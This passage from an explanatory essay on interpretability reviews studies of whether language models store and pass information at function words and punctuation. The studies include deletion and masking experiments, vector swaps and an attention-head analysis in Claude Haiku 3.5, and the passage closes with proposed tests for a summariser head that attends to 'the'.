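Both studies show what a trained classifier or decoder can extract from a representation. A head in the original model may not use that information, and its value vectors may be too small in norm to pass on much of it, as they tend to be for frequent words in BERT.

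### Deleting articles from the input

Razzhigaev and colleagues tested whether models need these words by deleting them from two sets of questions, MMLU and BABILong. In BABILong, a model has to find a few facts scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of unrelated text. The table gives accuracy with the original text and after deleting only "a", "an" and "the".

| Model | MMLU, original | MMLU, no articles | BABILong, original | BABILong, no articles |
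|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.8% | 38.6% | 42.0% | 38.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.3% | 41.3% | 37.3% | 36.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.0% | 41.5% | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 36.2% | 35.6% | 36.6% | 34.8% |

Accuracy on MMLU fell consistently but only slightly, by 0.6 to 1.5 points, and the smallest of these drops could easily be chance. On BABILong, accuracy fell by up to 3.4 points in three of the four models and barely changed in Llama-3-8B.

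Deleting all common function words lowered MMLU accuracy by 3.0 to 6.5 points. But removing words such as "in" and "on" can change a question's meaning, so Razzhigaev and colleagues had GPT-4o delete only the function words and punctuation that did not affect the meaning. Accuracy still fell by 1.6 to 3.1 points on MMLU and by 2.8 to 6.1 on BABILong. They conclude that models often store important context at these tokens.

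Deleting a function word is a poor test of whether it carries information because deletion changes much more than the information available to later tokens. If we delete "the" from "She closed the door", the model loses the signal that a noun is coming and has to process "She closed door", a kind of sentence that was rare in its training data. Every later token also moves one position earlier, and "door" follows a different word, so the output changes even in heads that never attend to "the". Deletion can also hide a real dependence on "the", because the model may store at "closed" what it would otherwise have stored at "the".

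To test a particular head, researchers can leave "the" in the text and block only that head's attention to it. However, the blocked weight moves to other words, as it does when a model loses its attention sink, and this confounds the result. Replacing the value vectors at "the" with their average avoids this problem because it leaves the attention weights unchanged.

### Lost information and unfamiliar text

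O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, found a way to separate lost information from the effect of unfamiliar text. They trained new models with the GPT-2 design on Wikipedia articles from which they had already deleted certain words. The deletions affected only a stretch of 512 tokens, and the models had to predict the intact text that followed it. The share of useful information that a deletion removes is

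$$A = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{full}}$ is the prediction error of a model given the whole earlier stretch of text, $L_{\text{none}}$ is the error of a model given none of it, and $L_{\text{deleted}}$ is the error of a model trained and tested with the deletions. If these errors were 2.90, 3.00 and 2.92, the deletions would have removed 20% of the useful information.

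Deleting everything except nouns removed 20% of the information useful for predicting the next 256 tokens. Keeping verbs as well reduced this to 13%. For the 256 tokens after that, models given only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs predicted slightly better than models given the full text. O'Connor and Andreas think this is because the shorter context left less room for overfitting.

They also trained a model on intact text and deleted words only when they tested it, and the same kinds of deletion then did considerable harm. Most of that harm must have come from the model's unfamiliarity with text that had words deleted, since models trained with the deletions did well without the missing words. Some of the drop that Razzhigaev and colleagues measured probably has the same cause.

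These results concern words far from the one the model is predicting. They also do not show what an ordinary model does with "the". A model trained on normal text may store some information about the context at "the" and come to depend on it there, whereas a model that never sees distant function words has to store that information at other tokens.

### Hiding function words from attention

Hiding a word from attention is a more relevant test of what a head does than deleting the word. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*. They gave language models prompts with four solved examples of a task, such as sorting news articles by subject, followed by a new case. To hide a token, they let the model process the examples normally and then prevented the new case from attending to that token.

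The hidden tokens included "the", "of", "and", punctuation marks and line breaks. The table gives average accuracy on six classification tasks, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Full prompt | All of these tokens hidden | Hidden, except line breaks | Deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0% | −9.9 | +0.2 | +0.3 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8% | −9.1 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Llama 13B | 70.4% | −2.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
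| Llama 33B | 81.6% | −4.3 | −1.0 | −0.7 |

Hiding these tokens lowers the models' scores, but most of the drop disappears when the line breaks are left visible. The models therefore seem to use information at line breaks but depend little on "the" and the other tokens on the list. One caption in the paper describes the test with visible line breaks the other way round, but the text and the higher scores both fit the description here.

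Bai and colleagues nevertheless have good evidence that models pass information through tokens with little meaning of their own. Hiding the examples' content words from the new case changed average accuracy in these four models by between −2.0 and +0.2 points, while deleting the words lowered it by 5.3 to 19.9 points. The content words clearly mattered, but the new case did not have to attend to them directly, so their information must have reached it through tokens that were still visible.

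Those tokens were probably the fixed parts of the prompt, such as "Article:" and "Answer:". Hiding these labels while keeping line breaks visible lowered accuracy by 5.4 to 17.9 points, whereas hiding function words and punctuation lowered it by at most 1.0. "The" may still hold copies of the same information, which the models don't need as long as the labels are visible.

Other researchers have tested whether a token stores information by changing its vector. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) did this with punctuation in GPT-2, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model, after training all three to answer questions about short lists of facts and rules. In one test, they replaced the vector at the period after "Dave is nice" with the vector at the period after "Ben is purple", then asked "Is Ben purple?" If the model answers yes, the period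 must have carried the fact about Ben.

In the DeepSeek model, such a swap at layer 4 made about 60% of the answers match the inserted sentence, compared with about 20% at most other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but it was small in Gemma. Storage at punctuation therefore varies between models, and we can't infer from periods in GPT-2 that it also happens at "the" in a summariser.

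In another test, Chauhan and colleagues set vectors to zero, either at the periods and the question mark or at all other tokens. In five of GPT-2's twelve layers, the model needed the punctuation and could answer well from it alone. This was true of only one of DeepSeek's 24 layers and none of Gemma's. The GPT-2 result is less surprising than it sounds, because the question mark comes last in their example prompts and such a model normally gives its answer at the last token. In the upper layers, everything the model needs should already be there. The swap is the better test because it replaces one ordinary vector with another, and it would work just as well on "the".

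### Models trained on altered English

Function words may matter more for grammar than for the content of a text. Yang and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 Small from scratch on versions of Wikipedia text in which they had altered 116 function words, including determiners, prepositions, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. They trained the model on each version three times, with different random seeds.

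One version removes all function words. Another replaces them with only five, one for each grammatical class, and a third gives each function word ten invented variants. Two versions break the link between a function word and its grammatical role. One of these chooses function words at random, and the other chooses them based on the next word. The last version moves function words away from the edges of phrases, so "in the garden" becomes "the in garden".

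The researchers tested the models on BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one is grammatical. A model is right when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The researchers altered the test sentences in the same way as the training text and left out pairs that depended on the choice of function word.

| Function words in the training text | Grammar score | Spread across heads (bits) |
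|---|---|---|
| Natural | 72.7% | 2.74 |
| Only five | 70.9% | 2.87 |
| Ten invented variants of each | 69.7% | 3.53 |
| Moved away from phrase edges | 69.7% | 4.02 |
| Determined by the next word | 67.4% | 3.60 |
| Random | 67.0% | 3.64 |
| None | 60.7% | – |

Every alteration lowered the grammar score, although the drop for the version with five function words could be due to chance. Breaking the link between function words and grammatical roles lowered it more than changing the words' frequency or position. Removing function words lowered the score by 12 points. The models had trained on text without these words, so unfamiliar input can't explain that drop. The largest drop, from 89.7% to 59.1%, was on irregular verb forms, perhaps because "had" and "was" help a model learn the difference between "broke" and "broken".

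These losses are consistent with the results of O'Connor and Andreas. Function words seem to help a model with the grammar of their own sentence, while distant ones add little to its predictions. A head that links words to nearby articles could therefore be useful. There is less reason to think that a head is useful if it attends to every "the" in a document.

The last column of the table concerns the heads. For every word in a test sentence, Yang and colleagues found the other word with which it had the strongest attention link in a given head. The head's score is the share of words whose strongest link is to a function word:

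$$S_F(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{strongest link of word } i \text{ is to a function word}\big]$$

They then identified the highest-scoring head for each BLiMP category. With natural function words, a few heads, mostly in layers 3 and 4, scored highest in most categories. With altered function words, the top places were usually spread over more heads. This spread is measured as entropy in bits, so a value of $H$ corresponds to about $2^H$ heads with equal shares of the top places.

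The difference is less certain than the averages suggest. In the three natural runs, the spread was 2.05, 2.47 and 3.71 bits, equivalent to about 4, 6 and 13 heads. In the third run, the natural model had a larger spread than three of the five altered models with the same seed. Function-word heads were therefore concentrated in two of the three natural runs.

These heads also may not be fixed on function words. The score counts strongest links, so a head can score well with only a moderate share of its attention weight on them. It combines both directions of attention, so "the" attending to an earlier verb can count as much as a noun attending to "the". It also includes attention to the first word of a sentence, which GPT-2 often uses as an attention sink. If that word is "the", a head using it as a sink will look like a function-word head. This probably doesn't explain why the heads are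 more concentrated in the natural models, since the sentences with random function words have them in the same places.

### Masking and deletion in these models

Yang and colleagues ran two tests of whether the trained models use function words. In one, they deleted the function words from the test sentences. In the other, they masked the words, leaving them in place but blocking all attention to and from them. A masked word still takes up a position, but no information passes between it and other tokens.

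Deleting function words lowered the scores of all the tested models, and the one trained on natural English lost the most. Scores dropped least for the two kinds of model in which function words had lost their grammatical role. One would expect this order if the natural-English model had learned to use function words for grammar. But text without function words may also be especially unfamiliar to a model that depends heavily on them in training.

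Masking function words did less harm than deleting them, and its effects varied from run to run. The models with ten variants of each function word had the largest average drop, but it was not statistically significant. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models do not consistently rely on which function word is present. They attribute part of the difference between deletion and masking to position, because a masked word still keeps its neighbours apart.

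Masking is the more relevant of the two tests for a head that attends to "the", and it gives only weak evidence that the representations of other words depend on information held at function words. But the test blocks function words in all 144 heads at once and measures only grammar, so it could miss a head that uses "the" to pass on the topic of a text.

### A head that attended to an unrelated "a"

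In one well-documented case, a head responded to something an earlier head had stored at an article. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that the AI company Anthropic built to examine attention heads. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's language models.

The first step was to list the tokens that a middle-layer head attended from and to most strongly. Both lists were mostly place names, with some names of people and teams. But in one text, the head put 0.87 of the attention from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", on the "a" in "we've had a real laugh", which has no obvious connection to "Ivory".

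Other examples suggested that the head links things that do not belong together. It attended to the basketball player Jason Kidd from "Knicks", but not from "Nets", the team he is better known for. Luger and colleagues tested this with 185 sentences that each listed five cities as being in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities.

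The head's queries and keys explain this. With the average over all countries and cities subtracted, a country's query had a cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and 0.01 with those of other cities. Before the head applied its matrices, the similarity between a country and its own cities was 0.17. The head therefore reverses the relation, so a country's token attends less to its own cities than to others.

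To explain the attention to "a", they divided each representation into features, directions that each stand for something recognisable, such as Zambia or a line break. In simplified form, if feature $m$ has direction $d_m$ and strength $f_m(i)$ at token $i$, the score between two tokens is

$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_{m,n} f_m(i)\, f_n(j)\; (W_Q d_m)\cdot(W_K d_n)$$

Each term is the amount that one feature of the attending token and one feature of the other token together add to the score. The pair that added most was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambia feature at "a".

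The text was about a trip to Zambia, so Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with the names of other places. Attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with its capital, "Lusaka". For the other 51 African countries they tried, the median was 0.27. These results fit the rule that the head avoids matching places, but 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so something else about "Ivory Coast" must have mattered.

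Finally, the researchers looked for the source of the Zambia feature. The only earlier word connected with Zambia was "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit. They ranked all heads by how strongly "a" attended to that word. This led them to a head in an earlier layer that wrote, at "a", the same Zambia features the later head responded to. The earlier head had stored information about the text at an article, and that information affected where a later head attended.

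Luger and colleagues did not test whether removing the Zambia features from "a" would reduce the attention. They say they understand this head only in part, since some of its examples have nothing to do with places. The stored information acted through the key of "a", which determines how much attention the word receives. The researchers do not report what the head took from the value vector of "a".

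### Applying these steps to a head fixed on "the"

Unlike a head fixed on "the", the Haiku head shifted its attention when the content of the text changed. Replacing one country with another reduced the weight on "a" to less than a tenth. In a fixed head, replacing "door" with "minister" should leave the total weight on "the" almost unchanged. If that weight did change, the head would be responding to something in the text, and we could look for the features responsible, as Luger and colleagues did.

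The total attention weight on "the" can stay the same while the weight moves from one occurrence to another, so researchers would have to record the weight on each occurrence separately.

If the weights never change, what matters is whether the value vectors differ between occurrences of "the". A simple measure of how much they vary over $n$ occurrences, taken from many articles, is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert W_O (v_j - \bar{v}) \rVert^2}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert W_O v_j \rVert^2}$$

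where $\bar{v}$ is the average value vector. Suppose the transformed vectors at two occurrences are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), and $R$ is 2/20, or 0.1, so most of what the head takes is constant. If they are (0, 1) and (0, −1), $R$ is 1 and there is no constant part. For a head that spreads its weight evenly, the variation within an article cancels out, so the comparison should be between the averages for different articles.

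A high value of $R$ would mean that the head writes something that varies, though the model might not use it. Researchers could then exchange the value vectors at "the" between an article about football and one about an election, as Chauhan and colleagues did with the full vectors at periods. If the summaries shifted toward the other article, the head would be passing on information about the content. If they stayed the same, the model would probably not be using the variation.

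The last step is to find out how the information reached "the". In the summariser's encoder, an earlier head could move information about the noun or the rest of the sentence to "the". If, in all earlier layers, "the" attended only to itself and to other occurrences of "the", it could not hold such information, by the argument Clark and colleagues made about BERT's separators.

These experiments should cover more than one kind of text. Luger and colleagues also examined an early-layer head in Haiku that they knew from earlier work on how the model tracks line width. There, the head attends from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of texts, it also does two unrelated things. It links the pieces of long words, so that "ability" attends to "interpret" in "interpretability". It also links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", but strongly only for the years 1000 to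 1986. Luger and colleagues found this range by trying one year after another in the same sentence.

The summariser was pruned using only news articles, so any second role like these that its head might have in other kinds of text, such as recipes or legal texts, could not explain why the head survived.
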